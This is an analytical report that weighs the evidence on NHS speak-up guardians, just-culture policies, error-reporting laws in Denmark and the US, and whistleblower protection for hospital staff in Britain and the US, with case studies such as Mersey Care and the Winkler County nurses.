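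| | Earlier year | April to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 16,199 (2019/20) | 18,113 |
| Involving patient safety or quality | 23%, about 3,700 (2019/20) | 17.0%, or 3,083 |
| Indicating detriment | 5% of 12,244, about 610 (2018/19) | 2.6%, or 475 |

The share of cases that involve patient safety has fallen, but the number has risen. At the 2025 rate, guardians would receive about 6,200 such cases a year, up from roughly 3,700 in 2019/20. Most of the growth in total cases has come from other kinds of case. In 2025, 41.6% of cases concerned inappropriate attitudes and behaviours, and 39.2% concerned the safety or wellbeing of workers. One case can fall into several categories.

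Hearing several thousand safety concerns a year is a real achievement if hospitals would otherwise have missed them. The published figures cannot confirm that, because they do not show how many concerns investigations upheld, how many were new to managers, or whether anyone fixed the problems. Individual stories suggest that at least some were new. One guardian realised that hospital porters never saw emails about speaking up because they had no access to computers, and designed a one-page poster for them. Porters then raised several concerns, and the trust changed the service. At the Royal Wolverhampton trust, according to the National Guardian's Office, 16 volunteer "champions" helped bring out previously unseen concerns among porters. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the role, but they describe managers learning of hazards through a route that did not exist before.

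### Did retaliation fall?

The share of cases indicating detriment fell from 5% to 2.6% because the number of other cases grew faster, so the fall is no evidence that managers treated whistleblowers better. The number of cases indicating detriment did not fall. There were about 610 in 2018/19 and 475 in six months of 2025, a rate of about 950 a year.

Guardians also learn of detriment only if someone tells them. Many people suffer it after going to their manager and before they meet a guardian. Others suffer it months after their case has closed, when they may have no reason to contact the guardian again. Feedback might reveal some of these cases, but one guardian had received it from only 33 of 89 people.

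Jones and colleagues saw a further sign of undercounting. Of the 87 guardians they asked, 68% said workers suffered detriment for speaking up, yet the national figure was only 5% of cases. In a separate survey of 592 guardians by the national office, only 45% agreed that people in their organisation did not suffer detriment. The gap between 68% and 5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first is a share of guardians and the second a share of cases. There were more than 500 guardians in late 2018 and 12,244 cases that year, or roughly 24 each. If 5% of cases involve detriment and they are spread at random, the chance that a guardian sees at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. A similar share of guardians would therefore be expected to say that detriment happens, even if the 5% figure were exactly right.

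Some reports of detriment also prove mistaken. In one case a manager had refused a holiday to someone who had spoken up, and the guardian found that the person had asked at the last minute, when the ward needed cover. But in interviews guardians also described plenty of cases that are hard to explain away. One woman's colleague found her emails to the guardian on an open computer, printed them and gave them to the person she had complained about, who then confronted her. The problem has persisted. *Staff tell Putney hospital bosses that speaking up brings repercussions* (McCarthy, 2026) reported that in October 2026 staff at the group running St George's and Queen Mary's hospitals in London told its board in public that colleagues who raised concerns had faced repercussions.

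The available feedback suggests that people who use a guardian are fairly satisfied. Of those who responded in the six months to September 2025, 74.1% said they would speak up again. But only 5,304 people gave feedback, out of 18,113 cases, so the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 92%, depending on how the others would have answered. The people who were most harmed may be the least likely to answer. In the Francis survey, taken before guardians existed, 72% said they would probably raise a concern again. The two groups are too different for an exact comparison, but the similar figures don't suggest a large improvement.

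### What staff in general think

The staff survey reaches people who have never contacted a guardian, so it is a better guide to how many staff across the NHS fear speaking up or think it futile. An index built from four survey questions rose from 75.5% in 2015 to 78.7% in 2019, and the national office said that the NHS had much to celebrate. The questions covered whether staff knew how to speak up, felt secure doing it, felt encouraged to report, and expected fair treatment after an incident, but not whether the organisation would act.

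By 2025 the speaking-up score, which now includes questions about action on concerns, had fallen from 6.45 to 6.37, its lowest in five years. All four of its measures fell, and the score held steady only in ambulance trusts.

| Staff survey measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice | 71.9% | 71.1% |
| Confident the organisation would address them | 56.7% | 55.5% |
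| Action gap | 15.2 points | 15.6 points |

In 2025, 61.5% of staff felt safe to raise concerns of any kind, and 47.6% believed that the organisation would act on them. The National Guardian's Office described the gap between these figures as widening. On the clinical questions, the gap has barely changed since 2022, but the share who feel safe and the share who trust the organisation to act have both fallen slightly. Close to half of staff doubt that their employer would deal with an unsafe practice if somebody pointed it out.

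Guardians did not transform how staff across the NHS feel about speaking up; a change that large would have shown in the survey. A smaller benefit is quite possible. Confidence might have fallen further without guardians, given the pandemic and the pressure on staff since. A survey of all staff also probably couldn't detect what guardians do for the people who use them. Guardians handled 25,209 cases in 2022/23, while 612,129 people answered the 2022 survey. Even if every case had made a frightened person confident, and all of those people had answered the survey, the score for feeling secure would have risen by about four percentage points. Guardians could have a bigger effect only if other staff heard that speaking to one had worked.

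Every trust was under the same requirement, so there were no exempt trusts for comparison. Researchers could still study Scotland and Wales, which took different approaches to speaking up, as Jones and colleagues recommended. They could also check whether staff confidence rose more in trusts that gave their guardian more time, but trusts chose those hours themselves, so other differences between them could explain the result.

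### Closing the national office

In a July 2025 review of patient safety across health and care, Penny Dash recommended that employers take over the responsibilities of the National Guardian's Office. Related national work would move to NHS England, which oversees the health service, and sit with its other work on staff voice. The office closed on 30 June 2026. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out the new arrangements and summarises responses to a consultation that ended in February.

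There is a reasonable case for the change. Only an employer can fix a staffing problem or discipline a manager who retaliates, so it makes sense to hold employers responsible for whether speaking up works. Many respondents to the consultation thought the office's reviews had not had their intended impact. Most of the about 4,000 enquiries the office handled each year were about training, contact details and data returns, which do not need an independent body. NHS England also expects to use what guardians hear when it writes policy on patient safety and staff experience.

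Leaving employers to decide is the weak point, because most trusts in the study by Jones and colleagues gave the role very little time or money when they were free to choose. Under the new arrangements, each employer must publish its guardian's contact details, ensure the guardian completes the basic training, and arrange psychological support once a national scheme ends on 31 December 2026. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, will check trusts' arrangements when it assesses how well they are led. If inspectors look closely at guardians' time and support, they could put more pressure on a neglectful trust than the old office did. Ministers have also kept guardians in the standard NHS contract for 2026/27.

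NHS England now provides the online training, supports guardians and their networks, and maintains national guidance. The office's separate reviews of speaking up and the public register of guardians have ended. The annual refresher training, once compulsory, will become optional if it continues.

Some consultation respondents objected that guardians might hesitate to seek advice from NHS England because it is also a regulator. A guardian with a problem involving their own chief executive would be describing it to an organisation that has power over the trust. Other respondents welcomed the extra authority. NHS England replied that expert staff would give guardians confidential one-to-one support, and that this work would be kept "suitably separate" from its role in receiving disclosures from whistleblowers. This assurance answers part of the objection if guardians believe it, but it does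 not replace a separate office that could say publicly when the NHS was failing to listen, as the National Guardian's Office did in its final report. However, that office was never fully independent, since NHS England and the Care Quality Commission funded it and had seats on its advisory board.

In October 2026, almost four months after the National Guardian's Office closed, the health secretary, Yvette Cooper, dropped a plan to abolish a comparable body, Healthwatch England, the independent champion for patients. MPs from several parties had protested against the plan (Patient Safety Learning, *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry*, 2026).

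The closure will also make guardians harder to evaluate. From April 2026 the national figures cover only NHS trusts and integrated care boards (the local bodies that plan health services). NHS England has paused collection from general practices and private providers for a year. About two-thirds of the guardians on the register in March 2026 worked outside trusts and these boards, so the published total of concerns will probably fall in 2026/27 even if staff raise as many as before.

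## Did just-culture policies make staff less afraid to report errors?

Staff usually go to a guardian about something other people have done or failed to do. But a nurse who has given a patient the wrong drug can't report the hazard without reporting herself. Just-culture policies are meant for people in her position. Most of the US hospitals in a study published in 2018 had adopted one, yet American hospital staff were almost as likely to expect blame for a mistake as they had been a decade earlier. The study behind the best-known success, at an NHS trust near Liverpool, had no comparison group.

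### How the sorting works

In the late 1990s Lucian Leape, a professor at the Harvard School of Public Health, told a congressional committee that hospitals' reporting systems picked up only 2–3% of major errors. He thought the biggest obstacle to prevention was that "we punish people for making mistakes". *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001) starts from this testimony. David Marx, an American consultant, wrote the guide for hospital executives as part of a Columbia University project on transfusion errors. He agreed that punishing honest mistakes does little for safety, but thought that no employer could promise to overlook everything, since some staff turn up drunk or do harm on purpose. A hospital therefore has to decide which conduct it will punish.

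In his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, the British psychologist James Reason had suggested a way to find that line. His substitution test is to imagine a colleague with similar training and experience in the same situation. If the colleague would probably have done the same thing, punishing the person who did it makes little sense, because the next person on the shift is likely to do it too.

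Marx's guide used four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowingly breaking a rule. In a later interview with the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Marx reduced them to the three that hospitals now commonly use.

| Conduct | What it means | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended slip, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing | Support the person and change whatever made the slip easy |
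| At-risk behaviour | A shortcut that raises the risk, such as doing a task from memory | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a serious and unjustified risk | Discipline |

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a blood thinner meant for the person in the next bed, on a ward where the rule is to scan each patient's wristband first. An investigator who follows the method asks four questions:

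1. Did the nurse intend harm, or was she drunk? If so, this is a matter for discipline or the police.
2. Did she break the rule on purpose? Perhaps she scanned the right wristband, turned round to answer an alarm and picked up the wrong cup. That is a human error, and the hospital should support her and look at how often alarms interrupt drug rounds.
3. If she did skip the scan on purpose, did she know that she was taking a serious risk?
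4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same? If the scanner's battery dies most nights and everyone on the ward checks names by eye, the answer is yes. Her shortcut is at-risk behaviour. She needs coaching, and the ward needs new batteries.

If the scanner worked and warned the nurse that the drug did not match the patient, and she overrode it to finish early, she was reckless. Few colleagues would have done the same. The patient received the same wrong drug in each case, and whether he bled afterwards does not affect how the hospital treats her.

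Two of Marx's examples show how far this departs from punishing by results. A phlebotomist, who draws blood, knew she had to label the tubes at the bedside. But the bright lights annoyed the patient, so she turned them off and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station, where she also put the patient's name on a stray tube. The patient later had a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion. In the other case, a technologist who did not get on with her supervisor avoided asking her for a required second check, forged an absent colleague's initials and issued the blood. It was the correct unit and nobody was harmed. A hospital that went by results would punish the phlebotomist and ignore the technologist, but Marx considered the technologist more culpable.

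Marx also asked whether the phlebotomist would have told the same story if she had known that a deliberate breach could bring discipline. She might have said that she had followed the procedure and didn't know how the tube got the wrong label. The hospital would then have learned nothing about the lights or the labelling.

The substitution test has its own weakness. In a department where everybody manipulates waiting times, as Donnelly reported at Stafford, each person can say that a colleague would have done the same. It is right not to blame the individual in that case, but the test then shifts responsibility to the managers who set the target, and they usually run the process.

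### The scores in US hospitals

Edwards (2018), in *An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture*, combined a survey that asked hospitals whether they had adopted just culture with public ratings of hospital quality and AHRQ's survey of staff attitudes to safety. Of the 270 hospitals that answered the adoption survey, 211 had adopted just culture. Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having "Just Cultures?"* (2018) gives 457 as the number surveyed, which would mean a response rate of 59%.

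Edwards found no link between just culture and the quality ratings, and no improvement in the score for "nonpunitive response to error", which measures how far staff expect fair treatment after a mistake. A column by a retired surgeon in Physician's Weekly (2018) reports more of the results. Only 45% of staff said that their hospital responded to errors without punishment, and managers' ratings were about 20% higher than staff's. Just culture also made no difference to how well doctors' reviews of one another's cases worked. Self-reporting was among the three main sources of cases for those reviews in only 25 hospitals, which were no more likely than others to have adopted just culture. Edwards advised hospital leaders to "be cautious about the Just Culture model" until somebody proved that it worked.

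The data are self-reported and come from a single point in time, and only 59 hospitals had not adopted the policy, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The 33 hospitals that rated the impact of just culture as strongly positive did have somewhat better reviews. Implementing the policy properly may have improved the reviews, or respondents who thought well of one programme may also have thought well of the other.

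Defenders of just culture can reply that Edwards tested the announcement of a policy that many hospitals never practised. *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior*, from the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, gives this some support. It describes leaders who can define all three kinds of conduct correctly while their personnel rules still punish people unjustly. But if every hospital that shows no change is treated as not having really adopted the method, no result could count against it. And if four in five hospitals say they have adopted a policy but few manage to practise it, that is also a finding about the policy.

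AHRQ's first report of results from its hospital survey, published in 2007, gave the average score for nonpunitive response to error as 43%, the lowest of the 12 areas covered. American Medical News (2012) reported that half of nearly 600,000 staff believed their mistakes were held against them. About a fifth of hospitals had improved their score, and 16% had got worse. In 2016 AHRQ ran a webcast on using just culture to raise the scores, *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results*.

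| Year | Version of the survey | Average favourable score on response to error |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | First | 43% |
| 2018 | First | 47% |
| 2021 | Second | 64% |
| 2024 | Second | 64% |

Most of the jump between 2018 and 2021 comes from a change in the survey questions. The second version, described in AHRQ's *2021 SOPS Hospital 2.0 Database Report* (2021), has four questions, including one on whether the unit "focuses on learning rather than blaming individuals". About 71% agreed, which raises the average.

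The new version of the survey keeps two of the older complaints, and the answers suggest some improvement. In 2012, half of staff thought that mistakes were held against them, so at most half can have disagreed. In 2021, 62% disagreed. The share who disagreed that a report feels like writing up the person and not the problem rose from at most 46% to 58%. But the newer questions ask about the respondent's own unit, which people may judge more kindly than the hospital, and respondents can now answer "don't know". The hospitals also differ from round to round. They volunteer their data, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* warns that they do not represent US hospitals in general.

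The 2024 round covered 284,036 people in 445 hospitals, according to *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders. The average score was 64%, no gain in three years, although the set of hospitals may again have changed. Even ECRI's *Analysis of punitive workplace cultures across industries signals improvements are still needed*, written with the company that Marx founded to sell the method, concluded that punitive workplace cultures still need to improve.

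Hospitals varied widely around the average. Scores in 2021 ranged from 34% to 91%, so staff in some hospitals do expect fair treatment. Nobody has shown that just culture explains the difference. To find out, researchers would need to know when each hospital adopted the policy and what its managers did differently afterwards, then track each hospital's scores over several years.

### Mersey Care

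Some critics think the method fails because it still begins with the question of how bad the person's conduct was. Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, argue that this discourages people from coming forward and changes the stories they tell when they do. It also leaves open who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and a person's rank can decide whether a punishment looks fair. Restorative just culture focuses instead on who has been hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to meet that need. The people hurt may include the staff member who made the mistake.

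Mersey Care, a community and mental health trust with about 8,000 staff, adopted this approach over 18 months from 2015. It had many disciplinary cases, and its first attempts to make the process faster and better had little success. It then replaced investigations of suspected offenders with conversations among everyone an incident had affected. Managers stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat. The trust also removed judgmental language from its policies, recruited volunteers as just-culture "ambassadors", and cut the time allowed for reviewing incidents from five working days to 72 hours.

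Kaur and colleagues report that disciplinary and suspension cases in two of the trust's units fell 44%, from 66 to 37. Staff reported between 7% and 18% more adverse events each year from 2014 to 2017. Requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378. The researchers estimate the financial benefit at about £2.5 million a year, roughly 1% of the trust's costs.

The fall in cases is weaker evidence than it looks because the reform included a freeze on suspensions, which would reduce suspensions whether or not staff felt safer. The rise in reports is more relevant, but the figures start in 2014, before the reform, so some of the increase may reflect an earlier trend. Kaur and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of trust, assuming that the true number of incidents stayed about the same. Staff turnover had also begun to fall by early 2015, and the trust was taking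 part in a national programme to retain staff. Before the reform, half of the clinical staff said they felt inhibited about discussing adverse events. The paper doesn't report a later answer to the same question, which would have been the most direct test of fear.

The savings depend on a few lines of the accounts, adjusted for inflation and for other organisations that the trust took over.

| | 2014/15 | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
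|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary costs | £157m | £157m | £143m | £154m |
| Total running costs | £212m | £220m | £218m | £216m |

The paper compares the average salary bill for the first two years with the average for the last two, finds a difference of about £9 million, and calls this about £4 million a year. The difference is already a yearly figure, so halving it looks like a mistake that understates the saving. The bigger problem is that most of the difference comes from 2016/17. By 2017/18 salaries were only £3 million below their starting level, and total running costs were £4 million higher than in 2014/15.

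Very little of the salary saving has a known cause. Paid suspensions account for about £50,000 a year and sickness for about £110,000. Legal and termination costs fell by a further £1 million or so, and that drop is easier to connect with fewer disciplinary cases. The researchers credited half of the combined £5 million to the reform. They call that split conservative, but it is an assumption, and nothing in the data supports one half over a quarter or a tenth.

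The researchers interviewed the chief executive and other senior people, and acknowledged that hearing directly from frontline staff would have been valuable. Two of the five authors worked for the trust, including Amanda Oates, its director of workforce. The interviewees included the holder of that post. NHS England (2021) describes the research as a planned study "on highlighting the economic case for just culture", which is an odd purpose for an evaluation.

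Later claims have been larger. NHS England's *Sharing good practice Mersey Care* (2019) reports a 54% fall in disciplinary investigations over two years in which the workforce more than doubled. Northumbria University's *Restorative Just Culture CPD course launch*, which announces a course the university runs with the trust, reports that investigations fell by 85% and suspensions by 95%. Robert de Boer, who co-wrote the study, has since made more modest claims. In *Evaluating culture restorative practices*, he and Kaptein describe the evidence for economic benefits as "anecdotal".

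This doesn't mean the reform failed. A fall of that size in disciplinary cases is good for the staff who would otherwise have faced one, and the trust stopped doing something that seems to have frightened people. A better test would be inexpensive because every NHS trust takes part in the same annual staff survey. A researcher could compare Mersey Care's answers on fair treatment after an error with those of similar mental health trusts, starting some years before 2015.

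### Laws that protect the report

A new chief executive can abandon a hospital's just-culture policy, and the policy does not bind regulators or courts. Some countries have therefore passed laws to protect staff who report errors.

Denmark's Act on Patient Safety, in force since 2004, requires health professionals to report any safety incident they become aware of. According to Larsen's *Legislative Regimes of the Danish Reporting System*, a presentation from the Danish Patient Safety Authority, once they report, their employer cannot discipline them, the authority cannot take supervisory action against them, and the courts cannot impose criminal sanctions. Nobody may disclose the reporter's identity. In England, the Bristol panel had asked for a narrower protection that would stop employers from disciplining staff who reported within 48 hours. The Health Foundation, a British charity, contrasted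 the Danish rule with a proposal in Francis's Stafford inquiry to make misleading people about safety incidents a crime.

The law protects staff who report from action taken "on the basis of a reported patient safety incident", in the wording given by Graversen (2019). If a patient complains about the same event, the complaint can presumably proceed on its own evidence, so reporting an error does not give immunity for it.

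Even with this protection, reporting stayed far from complete. Moeller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and feedback*, cite an estimate that only 4% of incidents reached the national database, though it seems to come from a study of an emergency department and may not hold elsewhere. They also cite an evaluation from 2006, two years after the law took effect, in which 16% of doctors and 20% of nurses said they did not report incidents because they doubted the system could prevent future ones. In the same evaluation, 10% of doctors and 16% of nurses said they did not report because they thought reports were badly handled. A guarantee against punishment does not address these doubts about whether reporting is useful.

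Moeller and colleagues surveyed 185 of the staff who handle reports in one Danish region. The most common explanation for errors was procedures for handling medicines and equipment, which 58% said were often or always the cause. Only 16% said the same about the way work was organised. Although the law had removed the punishment, 45% still said personal factors were often or always the cause, making these the second most common explanation. The staff were also much less likely to talk to the person who had reported an incident if that person worked in another department or hospital, and the reporter might reasonably conclude that nobody had read the report.

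Reported incidents in Danish hospitals fell from 51,039 in 2013 to 42,797 in 2016, according to CPH Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017). An official quoted there could not tell whether care had become safer or staff had stopped using the system, a common problem with counts of reports. Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010), in *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*, reviewed the literature, interviewed people who knew the system, and found no evidence that the Act had improved patient safety, despite the money spent on it. By the Act's thirteenth year, the authority was asking whether everyone should still report everything.

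The United States chose a voluntary scheme. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports and analyses of errors to expert bodies called patient safety organisations. Courts generally cannot force anyone to hand over that material, so hospital lawyers have less reason to discourage staff from writing errors down. This protection does not cover original medical records, which patients can still use if they sue. The Act also forbids employers to punish anyone for reporting in good faith, whether directly to a patient safety organisation or to the hospital so that it can pass the report on.

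The Act's effect on reporting is hard to judge. The HHS inspector general's finding that hospitals missed 49% of harm events comes from thirteen years after the law passed, and no comparable figure exists from before it. In a companion memorandum, the same office found that hospitals were required to report externally only 15 of 94 events they had captured (Office of Inspector General). Hospitals choose whether to send anything else to a patient safety organisation. These organisations can compare hospitals. *Safety Culture and Risk Reliability in Health Care*, from the Harvard-linked patient safety organisation AMC PSO, reports that leaders viewed their hospitals' response to errors more favourably than frontline staff did, as Edwards also found.

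England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which started work in October 2023, investigates hazards that may affect many hospitals and does not assign blame. Parliament gave it a "safe space" that, with narrow exceptions, bars it from passing on what witnesses tell it, even to their employer or professional regulator. This protection can do little to raise the number of reports, because it begins only once investigators have decided to look into something, and they look into only a small number of subjects. It is meant to get fuller answers from people who already know that something went wrong. It is difficult to establish how much fuller those answers are, since no one can observe what a witness would have said without the protection.

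The Health Services Safety Investigations Body was less than two years old when the Dash review of July 2025, which also ended the National Guardian's Office, recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission as a distinct unit. Ministers accepted this, although the merger needed a new Act of Parliament. The Commission inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The legal protection for witnesses' statements can survive such a move, but it may not reassure a frightened nurse if the investigator works for the hospital regulator. Respondents to the consultation on guardians raised a similar worry about NHS England.

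### Accusing a superior

Just culture is about how to treat someone who made a mistake, so it does little for someone who has made none. Bolsin had no error of his own to report at Bristol, and Donnelly was complaining about short-staffing and other people's conduct, so Marx's categories would not have helped either of them. Most internal safety dissent at AI developers is like theirs. An engineer who thinks a release is premature is objecting to a decision made higher up.

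The survey data fit this objection. In AHRQ's 2021 results, 83% of respondents said staff in their unit speak up when they see something that may harm patient care, but 72% said staff do so when the person acting unsafely has more authority. In 2012, slightly less than half felt free to question the decisions or actions of those above them. These are impressions of what colleagues do, and real behaviour may be worse.

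Just culture could still help such people indirectly. A surgeon who expects a fair review after a bad result has less reason to attack the anaesthetist who points it out, and colleagues also have more reason to back up the complaint. The witnesses in Ercole's model hold back because giving evidence could expose their own conduct, and a believable just-culture policy would lower that risk. The Danish duty to report may also help, since a nurse who reports a consultant can say that the law left her no choice. Nobody has measured any of these effects, and all of them depend on staff believing the promise of fair treatment.

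Just-culture policies also work better for errors than for deliberate decisions. A consultant who misreads a scan may welcome a system that treats the misreading as a slip. A chief executive who understaffs a ward to stay within budget has made a deliberate choice, and under Marx's scheme consciously disregarding a serious risk is recklessness, the one category that brings discipline. That executive has every reason to argue that the risk was small or the choice unavoidable, and to resent whoever put the warning in writing. In most hospitals, managers decide which category applies, and they are in no position to classify their own chief executive's conduct.

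## Did whistleblower laws protect the hospital staff who relied on them?

Hospital managers usually decide how to handle a concern, even when it is about them. Whistleblower laws let a judge overrule them. In Britain and the United States, some staff who suffered for speaking up have won money under these laws, but only after the harm was done, and many claimants got nothing. The best evidence that a law can prevent harm comes from American workplaces in general. Serious injuries fell in states whose courts began to let workers sue for heavy damages when an employer fired them for reporting danger or filing an injury claim.

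### How the UK Act works

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 applies in England, Scotland and Wales. It covers workers, including agency staff but usually not volunteers. The worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information points to one of these kinds of wrongdoing: a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to health or safety, damage to the environment, or a cover-up of any of these. A nurse who reports that a ward has too few staff to keep patients safe is describing a danger to health, but the Act probably doesn't protect her if she complains only about her own rota.

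The conditions become stricter the further the information travels.

| Recipient | What the worker needs, besides the beliefs above |
|---|---|
| The employer | Nothing more |
| A "prescribed person", an outside body on a government list | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit |
| The press or anyone else | The same belief in its truth, no motive of personal gain, and a good reason for going outside, such as an earlier report that got nowhere or a well-founded fear of retaliation |

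The Care Quality Commission is the main prescribed person for health care. *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), which the government commissioned from Grant Thornton in 2023, draws on 67 publications, 35 interviews and six focus groups. Some participating whistleblowers complained that certain sectors, including technology, had no specific prescribed person.

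A worker who suffers for a protected disclosure can take the employer to an employment tribunal. If the worker was dismissed, the disclosure must have been the main reason. For lesser harms, such as a blocked promotion, it need only have had more than a trivial influence. Suppose a trust dismisses a nurse who has warned about staffing and has also been late six times. If the tribunal accepts that lateness was the main reason, she loses, even if her warning made managers more eager to dismiss her. If the trust had instead refused her a promotion for the same mix of reasons, she would win.

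This gives employers an incentive to look for faults in anyone who speaks up. Lawyers told Grant Thornton that employers blame dismissals on the worker's conduct or on the way the worker made the disclosure. Most of the whistleblowers in the review did not know their rights when they first spoke up, and one who had raised concerns only in conversation struggled to prove to a tribunal that they had made any disclosure.

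The tribunal can award unlimited compensation, but only after the employer has done the harm. The only quick remedy is interim relief, which can continue a dismissed worker's pay until the hearing, but the worker has just seven days to apply. Other claimants had three months less a day to file when Grant Thornton did its research. An internal grievance can easily take longer than that, so some people had to sue their employer while it was still considering their complaint.

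### How many claims succeed

Campaigners often quote a 3% success rate for whistleblowing claims. Joseph England, a barrister who wrote a handbook on NHS whistleblowing, examines the source of this figure in *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’* (England, 2023). He sets out the outcomes of 1,961 claims in the official figures for 2020/21, which cover every kind of employer.

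| Outcome | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Settled through Acas, the state conciliation service | 33% |
| Withdrawn, often after a private settlement | 28% |
| Dismissed after the claimant withdrew | 11% |
| Struck out or dismissed before a full hearing | 13% |
| Lost at a hearing | 10% |
| Won at a hearing | 3% |
| Won by default, or ended in some other way | 2% |

About 13% of claims were decided at a full hearing, and the worker won roughly a quarter of those. Counting the claims that judges threw out earlier as losses brings the success rate down to 3 in 26, or 12%. *Making whistleblowing work for society* (2020), a report for the APPG for Whistleblowing, a group of MPs and peers, gives the same rate. Its figure comes from University of Greenwich researchers, who studied 603 cases from 2015 to 2018 that had reached at least a preliminary hearing. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, pointed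 out that the report's 12% leaves out everyone who settled or withdrew.

Grant Thornton's figure is much higher, classing 38% of whistleblowing outcomes between 2014 and 2021 as favouring the employee, compared with 42% for employment claims of all kinds. Settlements must account for most of the gap between its figure and the lower one. In 2020/21, claims won at a hearing, won by default or settled through Acas add up to 37%.

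Together, the figures suggest that a nurse who sues has a fair chance of getting some money but a very small chance of winning a judgment. It is unclear whether a settlement indicates a strong claim. England notes that employers can rarely recover their legal costs, so they may pay to end a weak claim, but they may also pay to keep a strong one out of the news. Many settlements come with a non-disclosure agreement. One whistleblower told Grant Thornton that they had settled because tribunal judgments are searchable and they did not want future employers to find theirs.

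A more recent article by the law firm Halborns, *More whistleblowing claims, zero success*, reports that none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded in the second quarter of 2025/26. If 3% of claims still succeeded, about 16 of them should have, and the chance of none succeeding would be far below one in a million. It seems more likely that the 519 includes many new claims that no tribunal had yet heard than that claimants' prospects have collapsed.

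Legal help might improve a claimant's odds. The Law Gazette reported an analysis of 2,969 judgments from 2011 to 2013 in which 44% of claimants with a lawyer won, compared with 32% of those who represented themselves. Lawyers tend to take stronger cases, which could explain much of the difference. More than half of the claimants had no lawyer.

The Grant Thornton review reached no overall verdict on the Act. Participants were mostly critical, but the review acknowledged that people whose concerns an employer resolves quietly are hard to find. Its evidence is therefore better for showing how the process goes wrong than how often. Even people who won their cases described the process as the worst experience of their lives, or said they were worse off than if they had kept quiet. One won, stayed in the job and was then refused promotion, with no way to go back to the same judge. In a written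 answer, *Disclosure of Information* (Dearden, 2025), the minister responsible accepted that the law "may not be operating as effectively as intended".

### The junior doctor and the training body

Chris Day was a junior doctor training in emergency medicine at the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in south London. According to Pinsent Masons' *Junior doctor wins court backing for whistleblowing status*, he had a training contract with a body that later became part of Health Education England (HEE), and a job with the Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust. He raised concerns about staffing and patient safety, and claimed that both organisations then treated him badly.

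HEE replied that the tribunal had no power to hear the claim against it, because Day was not its worker. The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed that this part of the case had no reasonable prospect of success. Junior doctors move between hospitals as they train, and depend on the training body for the next post and for progress towards becoming a consultant. If HEE was right, the organisation with the most power over a trainee's career could punish a whistleblower without breaking the Act.

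In 2017 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, as Fodder and Lewis explain in *Important new decision from Court of Appeal on worker status for whistleblowers*. The Act has an extended definition of "worker" for people whom one organisation supplies to another, and the court held that Day could rely on it even though he also had an ordinary employer. England (2017), in *The reach of whistleblowing protection and definition of 'worker'*, notes that the court left a new tribunal to decide whether HEE was covered, which depended on whether it had "substantially determined" the terms on which Day worked. By then the case had gone through three levels of court or tribunal over whether Day could bring his claim against HEE, and none had decided whether HEE had done anything wrong.

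The Act also left out job applicants, as Francis had complained in 2015. Regulations that took effect in 2018 forbid NHS employers to reject applicants because they appear to have blown the whistle. If the facts suggest that this happened, the employer has to prove that it didn't. That rule is better than the one most whistleblowers get, but it can help only applicants who have some evidence of why they were rejected, and interview panels seldom give a reason. The regulations also cover only NHS employers, so a private hospital can still reject an applicant for whistleblowing.

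### The Winkler County nurses

In the best-known US case, the county sheriff took part in the retaliation. Anne Mitchell and Vickilyn Galle were nurses at a small public hospital in Winkler County, Texas. In 2009 they sent the state medical board an anonymous letter about a doctor whose treatment of patients worried them. The doctor complained to the sheriff, who was his friend and patient, and the sheriff traced the letter to the nurses by searching their work computers. The hospital fired them, and prosecutors charged both with misuse of official information, a felony punishable by up to ten years in prison.

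Prosecutors dropped the case against Galle shortly before the trial. In February 2010 a jury took less than an hour to acquit Mitchell. Later that year the two nurses settled a federal lawsuit for $750,000, and in 2011 a jury convicted the sheriff of retaliating against them. The doctor pleaded guilty to related charges.

By the standards of whistleblower cases, this was a great success. The nurses received substantial compensation within about 18 months of their letter, and the state punished the individuals who had retaliated against them, which a British employment tribunal cannot do. But Texas law already protected nurses who reported a danger to patients, and it did not stop the hospital from firing them or the county from putting one of them on trial. The sheriff's conviction may have made other officials more careful, but the arrests may equally have discouraged nurses in small Texas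 towns from reporting.

### Protection that depends on the state

An American nurse's legal protection depends heavily on the state where she works. Most state laws forbid firing, demoting or suspending someone for reporting unsafe or unlawful practices, according to National Nurses United's *Whistleblower Protection Laws for Healthcare Workers*, a trade union's guide. California protects the right of health-facility staff to speak privately with state regulators, according to Husch Blackwell's *California and Illinois Move Forward on Healthcare Laws to Protect Patient Safety*. New York widened its law during the pandemic to cover health workers who go to the media about unsafe care, and Colorado passed a similar law (National Law Review, *Spread of COVID-Whistleblower Legislative Protections Continues Unabated*).

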